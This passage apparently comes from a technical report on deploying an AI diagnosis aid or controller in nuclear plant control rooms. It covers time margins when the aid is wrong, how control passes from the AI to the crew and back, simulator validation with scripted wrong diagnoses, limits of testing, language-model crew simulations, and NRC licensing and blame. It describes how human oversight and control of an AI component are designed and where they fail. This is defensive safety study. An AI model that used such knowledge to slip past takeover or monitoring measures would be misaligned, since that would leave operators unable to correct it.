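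The time available must exceed the time required by a margin that covers the uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. If the gap between the two times is less than about 30 minutes, NRC staff examine the case more closely, and the plant should confirm its estimate by at least two methods. (The British figure of 30 minutes concerns how fast a fault develops, not the margin.)

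Suppose the crew has 30 minutes to stop a tube leak. Without the diagnosis aid, the crew needs 2 minutes to notice the problem, 10 to diagnose it and 12 to act. The table compares this with two cases in which the aid gives wrong advice. All the figures are illustrative.

| Minutes | Without the aid | Wrong advice | Wrong advice, with the four-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
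| Diagnose | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Act | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total required | 24 | 32 | 28 |
| Left of the 30 available | 6 | −2 | 2 |

Without the aid, the crew completes its response with 6 minutes to spare. If the aid gives wrong advice, the crew spends 8 more minutes on diagnosis because it pursues the wrong accident, and it completes the response 2 minutes too late. An aid can therefore use up the whole safety margin even if it has no control over the plant and the crew eventually reaches the right diagnosis.

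The plan would look doubtful even before such an accident. In experiments, pilots and clinicians have followed wrong automated advice, so it is a credible error for a reactor operator to do the same. If the crew needs 8 minutes to recover from that error, a 6-minute margin is too small by the NRC's suggested measure. The four-minute rule cuts the recovery time to 4 minutes, which the 6-minute margin covers.

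Average times would hide the responses that finish too late. Suppose the aid saves 4 minutes in the 95% of cases where it is right and adds 8 minutes in the 5% where it is wrong. The average saving is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 8 = 3.4 minutes, and a vendor could truthfully report this figure even if one response in 20 finished too late. The plant should therefore calculate the time required both with the aid switched off and with the aid wrong, and should not count the minutes it saves when it is right.

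A display with no safety function may still need this analysis. NRC staff also review the human factors of non-safety displays and controls, partly because operators use them to diagnose events and because they can divert attention. A plant modification also needs a human factors review if it could affect safety and changes operators' workload or the timing of their actions. It is less clear how the guidance applies when checking the AI is only an implied manual action that no safety analysis mentions.

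If the crew can't finish in time, the NRC suggests considering automation. For the diagnosis aid, it may be simpler to hide the display during events with little time to spare. The plant has to keep checking that crews can still act within the time required, since changes to equipment, procedures and training can slow them down. After years of using the aid, crews could also lose diagnostic skill and need more than the original 10 minutes for diagnosis.

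### When the display fails with the AI

The time estimates assume that the crew has its instruments. If the aid, the main alarm list and the computerised procedures all depend on one plant network, the crew would lose the AI and most of what it would use to replace it when that network fails. With only paper procedures and a small backup panel, the crew might take 3 minutes to notice, 13 to diagnose and 14 to act, which would leave no margin in the 30 minutes available (these figures are also illustrative).

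Under Attachment A, a plant may count only the alarms, displays, controls and equipment that would still work during the event. For staffing reviews, the same chapter lists the loss of alarms, displays, controls and computer-based procedures among the conditions applicants should consider. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) has separate sections for NRC reviewers on automation systems and on degraded interfaces and instruments, and a reviewer of the diagnosis aid would need both.

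A partial failure may be worse than a blank screen. If the pressure reading freezes while the rest of the display keeps updating, the crew may take the frozen value as evidence for the aid's diagnosis. Each reading should show its age or change appearance when out of date.

Directly wired meters are the most independent backup, but there is room for only a few, and operators may rarely practise with them. A second computer display can show more in a familiar layout, but it may share a network, power supply or software defect with the first. A plant can check its choice of backup by disconnecting the AI's network on the simulator. If the backup's steam-line radiation reading disappears along with the AI's diagnosis, the backup is not independent enough.

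### How control passes to the crew

The senior operator can simply announce that the crew is no longer using the adviser and have someone switch off its screen. Leaving the screen on would keep the information available, but people would still glance at it.

Taking over from the controller is harder. The crew could take over one function at a time, which is easier to manage but leaves a faulty AI in charge of the others. Taking over every function at once ends the AI's influence immediately but gives the crew many tasks at the same time. If a controller handling a tube rupture is faulty, the crew should probably take over all its functions at once, because a wrong diagnosis affects every step the controller takes.

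Designers must also decide what the valves do at that moment. Leaving them where they are avoids a sudden disturbance to the plant, but a wrongly closed valve stays closed. Moving them to a preset safe position avoids this problem only if such a position exists. In a tube rupture, the crew wants to close off the damaged steam generator and keep cooling the reactor through the intact ones, so the right valve positions depend on a diagnosis that the AI may have got wrong. Holding the valves still and showing the crew which ones the AI moved seems better here.

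The crew then needs to see which step the AI had reached, what it changed in the last few minutes and which equipment still works. Adelard recommends that users be able to return an AI system to a trusted state. This can help restore settings, but it cannot undo physical effects such as water already pumped into the reactor.

### How the crew knows that control has passed

If an operator presses "manual" and the software does not respond, the operator and the AI may both send commands to the same valve. If the AI has stopped but the operator thinks it is still working, nobody is in control. These faults show up as a valve that reverses for no apparent reason or does not move when it should.

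A software message that reads "manual" is cheap to add and can include details of what has happened, but it may show only that the change to manual was commanded, not that it occurred. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. A switch that physically disconnects the AI's output, with a lamp wired to the switch's contacts, gives better evidence that the AI is disconnected. The operator should then move one control slightly and check that an independent instrument responds.

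Crew members also need confirmation from each other. The operator can say "I have feedwater control", and the senior operator can repeat it back, as crews already do with procedure steps. If a confusing interface delays this exchange, the late intervention is at least partly a design problem, regardless of who is held responsible.

### When the AI may take over again

The fastest way to return control to the AI is to let it resume automatically when its fault signal clears. This relieves a busy crew, but an intermittent fault could switch control between the AI and the crew every few minutes. Requiring the senior operator's approval is safer, and waiting until the event is over is safer still. Both leave the crew with more manual work, which may itself be risky if the plant has reduced its staff on the assumption that the AI will be available.

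Returning control to the AI can also go wrong when the AI is working correctly. Suppose the AI had set a valve to 60% open before the handover, and the operator has since reduced it to 30% (illustrative figures). If the AI resumes from its old setting, it will move the valve back to 60%. It might also treat the operator's change as a plant fault and start to correct it. Before the AI reconnects, it has to read the current position of every control it will operate, and the crew should see its planned actions.

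Operators can prepare by letting the AI run with its output disconnected and comparing its requests with their own actions. An hour of agreement proves little if the plant was steady for that hour and the original failure occurred during a fast change. Adelard separates controlling an error, which stops further harm, from correcting it, which prevents the same error from happening again. Restarting the software may control the error without correcting it.

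The crew can start trusting the adviser again too easily. If it reports the wrong accident at 10:05 and the right one at 10:20, the correct report may not mean it has recovered, because by then the readings may have made the accident obvious to everyone. The crew should leave it switched off for the rest of the event, and the plant should keep it off until reviewers have replayed the signals and found out why it was wrong at 10:05.

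## Testing the crew and the AI together

The takeover plan, including the four-minute rule, is an assumption until real crews try it. Integrated system validation is a simulator test in which real crews use the complete design, including its equipment, software and procedures, to handle realistic events. In the United States, NRC reviewers judge these tests by the criteria in NUREG-0711, which also covers function allocation.

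### How the test works

The people who run the test must never have worked on the design, though they may work for the same company. The crews are licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and their experience and ages should match those of the plant's staff. The plant may not pick its best crews or reuse operators who took part in earlier evaluations. Some runs use the smallest permitted crew, which has the least time to check the diagnosis aid.

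The simulator has to match the control room closely, including the background noise and the delay before a reading reaches the screen. To test the diagnosis aid, it must also supply all 300 signals with realistic errors. If its signals are cleaner than the plant's, the aid will do better in the test than in service.

The scenarios should include accidents, loss of displays, sudden jumps in workload and situations in which people monitor an automatic system that matters to risk. The NRC warns against using too many scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or are likely to go well. In one of its examples, which suits the diagnosis aid, a steam generator tube ruptures after the radiation monitors on the steam side have failed. The main sign of a rupture is missing and the small changes in pressure and level could have other causes, so the crew has to reason from its knowledge of the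 plant. An aid that learned from ruptures with working monitors may fail in this case.

Evaluators record what the plant does, how well the crew performs its main tasks, how much effort goes into managing screens, and the crew's workload and situation awareness. Pass/fail measures decide whether the design is acceptable, while diagnostic measures help explain the result. The applicant must give a criterion for each measure and a basis for that criterion. The basis can be an engineering requirement, the performance of one accepted system or of many earlier ones, or expert judgement. The NRC does not accept a submission that only promises to work out the detailed method later. If criteria were not fixed in advance, a plant could see its crews take 13 minutes and then set the limit at 15.

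The intended-use statement for the diagnosis aid already contains most of the criteria, and crews working without the aid are the natural benchmark. Too few earlier systems of this kind exist to provide a norm.

Test staff can give answers away through hints, and operators who know that someone is watching may try harder than usual. Standard briefings and scripted telephone replies reduce these effects. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) discusses them further. The plant also balances the scenarios across crews and varies their order instead of assigning them at random, because random assignment evens out differences only when there are many crews.

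When performance misses a criterion, the evaluators record a human engineering discrepancy. The plant must resolve any discrepancy on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. Suppose two of eight crews follow a wrong diagnosis. The plant chose the crews to represent all its operators, so the error is evidence about the design, and retraining only those two crews is not enough. Analysts must consider whether the error points to a broader problem and whether several small discrepancies add up to a large one. If the designers change the screen, they would normally repeat the kind of test that found the problem and check that the change has not created a new one.

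### Making the aid wrong, silent or degraded

NRC reviewers already look for scenarios that provoke human errors, to see whether crews can recover. An AI component adds scenarios in which all the equipment works but the AI's advice is wrong. The table gives examples for the diagnosis aid, with illustrative details.

| State of the aid | Scenario | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A tube bursts and the aid names the event within a minute | The crew enters the correct procedure no later than crews without the aid |
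| Wrong | A tube bursts and the aid reports a leak inside the reactor building at 92% | The crew applies the four-minute rule and stops the leak in the time available |
| Silent | A tube bursts, the steam-line monitors have failed and the aid names nothing | The crew finds the rupture as often as crews without the aid |
| Degraded | Ten signals are missing, the most the crew may accept, and the diagnosis keeps changing | The crew notices the missing signals and checks other instruments |
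| Outside its list | An event that is not among the 25 occurs and the aid names the closest match | The crew does not start the procedure for the named event |

To test how a crew responds to a wrong AI diagnosis, engineers can either search for simulated events that the real model misdiagnoses or script a false diagnosis. Searching shows the crew exactly what the model would display, but it covers only the errors the engineers find. Scripting can cover any error, but the crew would easily spot an implausible one and so look better than it is. Scripted errors should therefore involve accidents that operators themselves tend to confuse.

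Surprising the crew is harder. A crew's response to the aid's first wrong diagnosis is the best evidence of what would happen at the plant, because later failures are easier to catch. In a series of ten runs, for example, the aid might diagnose the problem correctly in eight, wrongly in one and not at all in one. Crews talk to each other, so the wrong diagnosis would come in the third run for one crew and the eighth for another. The briefing would not mention how often the aid errs.

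Even then, operators expect an accident in a simulator, which they rarely do on a night shift in the plant. Instructors could make the test more realistic by including an occasional wrong diagnosis from the AI in ordinary training sessions over a year. The NRC wants applicants to allow a margin for performance that varies more in service than in the test, and to document differences between the test and the plant, such as the absence of pressure to keep producing electricity in the simulator.

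### After the model is retrained

NRC reviewers expect a new validation if a change to an existing plant may alter people's tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or interact with displays and procedures in a way that degrades performance. A minor change with little effect on workload or error may not need one. A vendor could argue that retraining a diagnosis aid is a minor change because the screen and the crew's tasks stay the same.

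This argument is incomplete because the new version may fail in cases that the old one got right. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers run 10,000 recorded and simulated cases through both versions. The old version gets 400 wrong and the new one gets 300 wrong, but 120 of those 300 are cases that the old version got right. The crews have learned to trust the aid in those 120 cases. The NRC calls a related problem negative transfer of learning, in which habits from an old design interfere with the use of a new one. The 120 new errors are the obvious source of scenarios for a new test.

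Frequent retraining of the AI can also leave a plant without eligible crews, since operators who took part in earlier evaluations should not take part again. A plant with six crews that uses three in each validation has none left to test the third version of the AI. It could borrow crews from a similar plant, but they would lack the habits that its own crews formed while using the old version. Retraining the AI less often may be more practical.

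### What eight successful crews prove

Suppose eight crews each face one wrong diagnosis and all eight recover. If the true chance of failure is p and the crews are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 8, p is 0.31. If crews failed 31% of the time, all eight would still succeed in about one of every 20 such tests. When n is large, p is close to 3/n.

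| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. At four runs a day and 250 days a year, 3,000 trials would take three years. If each trial had to be the first time a crew faced a wrong diagnosis, the test would also need 3,000 crews, far more than the 94 US reactors have. Testing eight crews ten times each would not give 80 independent trials, because a crew that handles one wrong diagnosis well is likely to handle the next one well too.

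Comparisons are just as weak. Suppose that a wrong diagnosis cuts the share of crews that choose the correct procedure from 95% to 75% (illustrative figures). In a test of eight crews, at least seven would still choose correctly 37% of the time, and a plant could easily conclude from that result that the wrong diagnosis did no harm.

A small test cannot prove reliability, but it is worth running because it is much better at exposing an unrealistic claim. If a safety analysis assumes that crews fail 1% of the time, the chance that two or more of eight crews fail is about 0.3%. Two failures would therefore be strong evidence against the assumption, although eight successes would do little to confirm it.

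### Why plants rely on limits and backups

When the model is tested without a crew, a computer can run 3,000 simulated accidents in a short time, but the result applies only to the mixture of accidents in the test. Repeating a case adds nothing because the output would be the same. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC have doubts about testing because the number of internal states multiplies as a system becomes more complex, and is extremely high in most AI systems.

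The three regulators said in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. A plant's risk calculation needs that probability for every part it relies on, and nobody can supply a defensible figure for the AI. The regulators do not rule out that better techniques will one day verify AI for uses with serious consequences, but developers would have to demonstrate those techniques clearly.

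In the meantime, they suggest that the system's integrity may have to come from its architecture. For example, a conventional limiter can block unsafe commands from the AI component that adjusts the water flow to a steam generator. Suppose 59 independent, representative tests without a failure support the claim that the AI issues an unsafe command in no more than 1 in 20 disturbances. If the limiter fails once in 1,000 demands (an illustrative figure), an unsafe flow reaches the plant in no more than about 1 in 20,000 disturbances. Supporting that figure by testing the AI alone would take about 60,000 trials without a failure. The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. A broken flow sensor that feeds both could cause the unsafe command and disable the limiter at the same time.

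A plant can also choose to use AI where its failure is tolerable. The three regulators give the example of AI replacing workers at a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The risk that the AI damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid.

Failures of the diagnosis aid are harder to guard against because the main backup is the crew, and the aid may change how reliable the crew is. A plant's safety analysis is stronger if it still holds when the crew loses several minutes to a wrong diagnosis than if it relies on crews almost never being misled.

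### Estimating operator error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. The results go into the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often combinations of equipment failures and human errors would lead to an accident. An older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), breaks a task into steps that either succeed or fail. Analysts give each step a basic error probability and adjust it for conditions such as stress, time pressure and the quality of the procedures (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, *TEAM-SimHRA*, 2026). Newer methods, such as the NRC's IDHEAS, use models of how people take in information and reach decisions.

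Suppose the basic probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01, high stress doubles it and a complicated event doubles it again. The estimate is then 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. To include the diagnosis aid, the analyst needs at least two more multipliers, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time and right advice halves the probability of a wrong diagnosis. Whether the aid helps overall then depends on the effect of wrong advice.

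| Wrong advice multiplies the error by | Error probability with the aid | Change from 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | Clearly better |
| 10 | 0.039 | Almost none |
| 15 | 0.049 | Worse |

No handbook value can settle which row applies. Even for ordinary human error, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement as persistent limitations. With an AI adviser, the error rate also depends on how often the model is wrong, how plausible its errors look and how long the crew has used it. There has hardly been a chance for serious events to occur in a control room with such an aid, and the error rates from the medical experiments do not apply to reactor crews. Future records of operator error will be useful only if they include what the aid was showing at the time.

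Validation can help here, because NRC reviewers expect it to check the risk assessment's assumptions about important human actions before analysts calculate the final figures. A validation with eight crews can show that an assumed error rate of 0.04 is far too low, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 0.03 from one of 0.05.

### Crews made of language models

One proposal for getting more data is to replace the operators in the test with language models, which can run as often as the budget allows. TEAM-SimHRA does this for two historical accidents. Xiao and colleagues argue that older methods treat operators as separate individuals and so miss what happens within a team, such as a junior operator keeping quiet about a doubt. They had three copies of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 play a senior, a middle-ranking and a junior crew member. In each round, the program gave the crew an update on the plant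 and the three spoke in turn. The Three Mile Island simulation had 15 rounds of about ten minutes each. Another copy then scored the transcript on five measures, including how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis or action and how much it suppressed dissent.

A run passed if it met every criterion the researchers drew from the historical record. Of the valid runs, 10 of 23 passed for Three Mile Island (43.5%) and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl (52.6%). These figures leave out eight runs whose scores the software could not read. In the passing Three Mile Island runs, the simulated crews took an average of 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in the accident. Every failed run missed the criterion for incorrect procedures, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to unstable scoring. They conclude that such simulations can produce measures of team reliability that traditional methods cannot, and that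 this is a step toward using them in risk assessment.

The close match in timing is much less impressive than it looks. After each round, a hidden moderator, also a language model, checked whether the agents were behaving as the real people had and privately corrected them if they were not. At Three Mile Island, it stepped in most often because agents were about to abandon the wrong diagnosis too early. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would otherwise have corrected themselves sooner than the real crew did. The moderator therefore caused part of the delay. All the valid runs also gave delays between 130 and 140 minutes, a range no wider than one round, so the small spread is weak evidence that the behaviour is stable.

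The finding on suppressed dissent has a similar weakness. Suppression reached 100% in every valid run. The researchers point out that they told no agent to suppress its own doubts, but the role descriptions specified each agent's rank and its tendency to challenge or defer to others. The model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents.

None of the three roles was an AI adviser, so the simulations provide no error rate for a crew with a diagnosis aid. Without the moderator, the agents' tendency to correct a wrong diagnosis early could make a simulated crew with such an aid look safer than a real one. A fair trial would use the simulated crews, with no moderator and no historical outcome to match, to predict the results of a new test with licensed operators before it takes place. Until then, a plant could reasonably use the simulations to look for misleading screens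 or difficult scenarios, then test those with real crews.

### How much testing the NRC looks for

A full set of NUREG-0711 activities may be excessive for a small reactor that needs little from its operators. Under NRC's interim guidance, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (DRO-ISG-2023-03, 2026), reviewers therefore tailor the review to each Part 53 application. Staff may also use the guidance for some new reactors under the older rules. A large existing plant that adds the diagnosis aid would still be reviewed under NUREG-0711.

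Reviewers follow five steps. They describe the plant and how it will run (characterisation), choose the features that may need review (targeting), select the applicant's human factors work on those features (screening), pick the standards to judge it by (grading), and assemble a plan with methods, staff and dates. They choose features by importance to risk, significance for safety and uncertainty, which may be high, for instance, because operating experience is limited. An AI component will usually rank high on uncertainty, even if its importance to risk is modest.

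Every review for an operating or combined licence should cover the function allocation, the staffing plan and the human actions important to safety, unless the underlying requirements do not apply. Integrated system validation is not one of these topics. If an applicant says that no human actions are important to safety, reviewers still check how it reached that conclusion. Applicants do not have to carry out every activity in NUREG-0711, but reviewers assess whether the applicant's work is enough to support each feature under review.

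Reviewers could therefore treat the same diagnosis aid very differently at two plants. At a pressurised-water reactor whose crew must close off a damaged steam generator within 30 minutes, the aid affects an important human action, and reviewers would have good reason to look for a validation in which the aid gives wrong advice. At a reactor said to shut down and cool itself without help, they might concentrate on whether that claim is sound. The nearest example in the NRC guidance is a computerised procedure system, where a reviewer could use an industry standard to judge the design and NUREG-0711 to judge the validation.

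Reviewers can read the test report or watch the test themselves, and the plan has to set dates that leave time for either. A vendor could upset this schedule by retraining its model after the NRC staff have watched the test, because the staff would then have seen crews work with a version that the plant will not install.

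## Who is responsible when the AI is wrong

Even a thoroughly tested diagnosis aid can mislead a crew. If harm follows, investigators, lawyers and the crew's colleagues will all ask who was responsible, but they may mean different things by "responsible."

### Four kinds of responsibility

Under the older US operator licensing rules, which FindLaw reproduces, someone actively performing as an operator holds a position on the shift crew and "carries out and is responsible for" the duties of that position. The NRC can suspend the licence of an operator who neglects those duties.

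The facility licensee, the company that runs the plant, is legally responsible for its safety. It chooses the AI component, writes the concept of operations and staffs the shifts. It may hire others to do work, but under the NRC's quality assurance rules it remains responsible for what they do. The company breaks the law if it allows an unlicensed technician to move a control rod.

The supplier owes the plant whatever the contract promises. Under 10 CFR Part 21, suppliers of "basic components", roughly the parts a plant needs for its safety functions, must also report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. If a plant buys the diagnosis aid as a display with no safety function, the vendor might have no legal duty to report that the model confuses two accidents, so the contract should require the vendor to report errors found at any customer's plant. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements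 for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a Part 57 for very small reactors that would let applicants define "basic component" themselves, which could give plants more influence over which suppliers have to report.

Suppliers are unlikely to pay for nuclear damage to the public. British and Canadian law makes the company running the plant liable and generally protects its suppliers from such claims. US law allows claims against suppliers, but the plant's nuclear insurance and indemnity also cover those suppliers.

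Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. A company may be held responsible for a defect that nobody could have found, and an engineer who hid a poor test result may deserve much of the blame even without a licence.

### Who may manipulate the controls

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Section 53.740 (in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*) covers who may operate a reactor. Under paragraph (c), a company may let only licensed people manipulate the controls, with limited exceptions such as trainees working under a licensed person's direction.

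The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines "controls" narrowly, as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. The motors that move the control rods are controls, and so, presumably, is a valve that adds boron to the cooling water. A valve that closes off a damaged steam generator after the reactor has shut down is probably not. Paragraph (c) therefore has little bearing on most of what the controller version of the diagnosis aid would do, although a wrongly closed valve could be dangerous.

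Paragraph (e) covers other equipment that may affect reactivity or power. In a pressurised-water reactor, for example, opening a turbine valve further draws more steam, which cools the water returning to the reactor and raises its power. An unlicensed person may operate such equipment only while a licensed person monitors plant conditions.

The older rules for existing plants, in 10 CFR 50.54, contain nearly the same restriction on who may manipulate the controls. They are stricter about the other equipment, which people may operate only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. An AI component that adjusts a turbine valve every few seconds could not get consent for each movement, so the operator would have to consent in advance by switching it on. Part 53 requires monitoring but not consent. This suits such a component better, but it also makes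 it easier for an operator to be formally in charge of actions he or she never considered.

### When an AI moves a control rod

An AI component cannot be a licensed operator because Part 53 defines an operator as "any individual" with a licence. The NRC notes that the Atomic Energy Act also defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls. One could conclude that an AI may never move a control rod because it has no licence.

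That conclusion would also apply to conventional equipment, which has moved control rods for decades. Many pressurised-water reactors have automatic controllers that move the rods in small steps to hold the water temperature steady, and nobody considers these controllers unlicensed operators. Paragraph (c) restricts what "anyone" may do, and that word normally refers to people. Part 53 also uses "automation" in its broad sense and does not treat learned systems differently. It therefore makes more sense to regard the AI as part of the equipment and to ask who switched it on or gave it a target.

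This reading leaves a gap because paragraph (c) restricts only people and paragraph (e) excludes controls. Taken literally, neither requires a licensed person to watch while an AI moves a control rod, although somebody must watch while a technician opens a turbine valve. The NRC probably did not intend this, and it could close the gap when it reviews the plant's staffing and concept of operations.

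A commenter on the NRC's draft rule imagined a plant where unlicensed people choose a "state" or "mode" for the reactor without manipulating its controls directly. The NRC replied that this may be permissible if these people do not operate anything that counts as controls and a licensed operator monitors the plant during any action that may affect reactivity. Under this approach, putting software between a person and the reactor does not remove the need for a licensed operator.

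The definitions in section 53.725 do not explain "directly" or "manipulate", so it is unclear whether a button marked "full power" counts as a control. Pressing it changes the reactor's power as surely as moving a rod lever does, but software has to turn the command into rod movements. If the button is a control, only a licensed person may press it; otherwise, anyone may press it while a licensed person watches. A company planning such a button would be wise to ask the NRC before designing the plant around either interpretation.

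### Load following

In one case, load following, Part 53 expressly lets a machine make a decision that could otherwise fall to an operator. A load-following plant automatically changes its output to match expected demand, in response to outside signals. A commenter wanted the definition to include manual changes, but the NRC refused because it considers them ordinary load changes that need no extra rules.

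Under paragraph (f), a plant may follow load if any one of the following can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation or that the condition of the equipment rules out: a licensed person, an automated control system, or a protection system with more cautious settings than the safety analysis relies on. For example, the grid's computer might ask a plant to cut its power from 100% to 50% in ten minutes when a pump is out for repair and the plant can safely change by only 2% a minute (illustrative figures). An automated control system may refuse that demand without consulting anybody. The monitoring requirement in paragraph (e) also does not apply during load following.

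The text does not exclude an AI component from this role. If the AI accepted a demand it should have refused, it would be hard to blame an operator whom the rule did not require to watch. The company would be accountable for relying on the AI. A simple limiter on the rate of change would reduce the risk.

The load-following exception to paragraph (e) does not settle whether a machine can "manipulate" equipment. The exception may exist because the outside signal can come from a person with no reactor licence, such as a grid dispatcher, rather than because the rule treats a machine as manipulating equipment.

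### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Paragraph (h) lets a plant in an emergency depart from a licence condition or from its technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, but only if a person approves first. That person must be a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator. After a plant has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may also give approval. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect the public, and there must be no "immediately apparent" permitted action that would protect the public equally well. The older rules in section 50.54 have a similar provision.

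The controller version of the diagnosis aid might calculate that cooling the reactor faster than the technical specifications allow would stop a leak sooner. It is allowed to recommend the faster cooling, but not to start it until a person agrees. Its designers therefore have to build the operating limits into the controller so that only a person can override them.

The senior operator who approves the action has to judge whether a permitted alternative exists, and the AI complicates this. A program might search thousands of possible actions in a few seconds and find a permitted one that no operator would have thought of. It is unclear whether that action is "immediately apparent" if it appears on the fourth page of a display. The program might also miss a permitted action and report that none exists. The operator could not check that in a minute, so the approval would largely rest on trust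 in the program.

### The dispute over one on-shift manager

Hybrid Power Technologies, which also objected to the concept of operations, wanted the NRC to go further in naming a responsible person. It proposed a new section giving one manager on each shift authority over all operations. Everyone on the shift would report to this manager, and no activity involving the plant could take place without the manager's explicit knowledge. The company argued that the causes of early accidents showed that nuclear plants are exceptionally complex to manage, and that a senior operator is too busy with the reactor to manage everything else. The manager would need only a site certificate and periodic training, and the NRC could object to an appointment.

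The NRC refused, calling the requirement overly restrictive for a rule meant to fit many designs. The agency instead examines the roles of operators and other staff in its human factors review. Companies may still appoint such a manager. Section 53.740(d) also requires senior operators to supervise the operators' licensed activities at interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities (plants not shown to control accidents without human action).

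The NRC's position is reasonable for a small reactor that one person can run. The proposal would also fit poorly with AI, because no manager could have explicit knowledge of every adjustment by a component that makes hundreds in a shift. But the company identified a real risk. If a maintenance supervisor can switch off the diagnosis aid and a senior operator can switch it on, each may assume the other knows whether it is fit for use. A plant without a single manager should at least name the person on each shift who decides whether the aid is fit for use.

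### Does the operator remain responsible?

An operator deserves blame for an AI's error only if they could have known that the AI was wrong, had time to respond and had the authority to intervene. Vendors and plants may say that an AI component only assists and that "the operator remains responsible". This is often correct as a description of the operator's duties, but it doesn't establish that the operator is to blame.

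An operator's knowledge of the plant depends heavily on the design of the control room. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* explains that operators who supervise automation keep track of the plant through displays, combined data and automation whose behaviour they can see, rather than by being near the equipment. It also describes designs in which one control centre would run several reactors, perhaps at different sites. An operator there may know only what the screens show, and would miss any error that the screens share with the AI.

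Having enough time to supervise includes being free to pay attention. When workers rearrange the fuel in a reactor, paragraph (g) of section 53.740 generally requires a suitably licensed person to supervise directly, and the company may not give that person other duties. Part 53 does not similarly protect an operator who supervises an AI component. The company can add this protection through the plant's staffing plan, which it must follow once the NRC has approved it.

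Authority must include a working means of intervention. The draft of Part 53 guaranteed that operators could shut down the reactor from their location, but only at self-reliant-mitigation facilities. After a commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might also work off site, the NRC extended the guarantee to them. But shutting down the reactor does not undo a wrong diagnosis. An operator who is formally allowed to overrule the aid but expects a disciplinary hearing for doing so also has little real authority.

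| Condition | Adviser, ten minutes to check | Adviser, two minutes to check | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The crew can compare the diagnosis with the instruments | The instruments are there, but the crew cannot work through them | The crew must also find out what the AI has already done |
| Time | Enough | Too little | Too little, since the valves are already moving |
| Authority | The senior operator chooses the procedure | The same, but mostly on paper | Depends on whether the crew can disconnect the AI |

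The conditions must also all be met in the same case. As an illustration, suppose operators recognise a wrong diagnosis in 80% of cases, but early enough to act in only half of those. Even with full authority, they can then prevent harm in 40% of cases.

The conditions are hardest to meet in region four of the regulators' chart, where the crew may be unable to check the AI in time. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC write that a human "may or may not be responsible" for a machine's behaviour, and it is most plausible in this region that the human is not. The operator still has duties, such as responding to alarms. But the company decided to depend on a component that nobody could check, and it cannot make the operator responsible for that decision by writing so in a procedure.

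The NRC has said that the key issue in operator licensing is whether the plant relies on the operator for safe operation, not how autonomous the plant is. It was replying to a commenter who complained that the rules were fixated on operators and ignored automation. Under this approach, a company that relies on operators to catch an AI's errors has to show that they can.

Some new reactors may rely on people very little. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) cites work by Sandia National Laboratories on very small reactors that stay safe with little intervention, where human tasks might be only a secondary check. The NRC says proposed Part 57 would allow designs for off-site or autonomous operation. It would also extend fitness-for-duty programmes, which include drug and alcohol testing, to people who make safety decisions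 remotely.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people close to an automated system often take the blame for its failures even when they had little control over it. She compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident.

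The official inquiry into that accident only partly supports her argument. The President's Commission called inappropriate action by the operators the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. But it traced their actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and it held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these shortcomings. Elish's argument is stronger as a warning about the first explanations people give, because an operator's mistake is visible within hours, while a flaw in training or design may take months to find.

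A defender of the usual arrangement could reply that somebody has to be in charge during an accident, when a crew cannot debate whether the vendor, the company or the senior operator should decide on a procedure. If that person is named in advance, everyone knows who can order the aid switched off. Personal accountability may also make people more careful, as experiments on automation bias found.

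This reply is convincing about who should have authority during the accident, but it does not show who deserves blame afterwards. A plant can give the senior operator the final decision and still consider what the operator knew, how much time there was and what authority he or she had before judging the operator's actions. This has a practical benefit, because operators who expect blame for every AI error may stop reporting the errors they catch.

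### Wrong advice, followed and overruled

Suppose a steam generator tube bursts, but the diagnosis aid instead reports a leak inside the reactor building. The senior operator accepts this diagnosis, the crew starts the wrong procedure, and the steam generator overfills.

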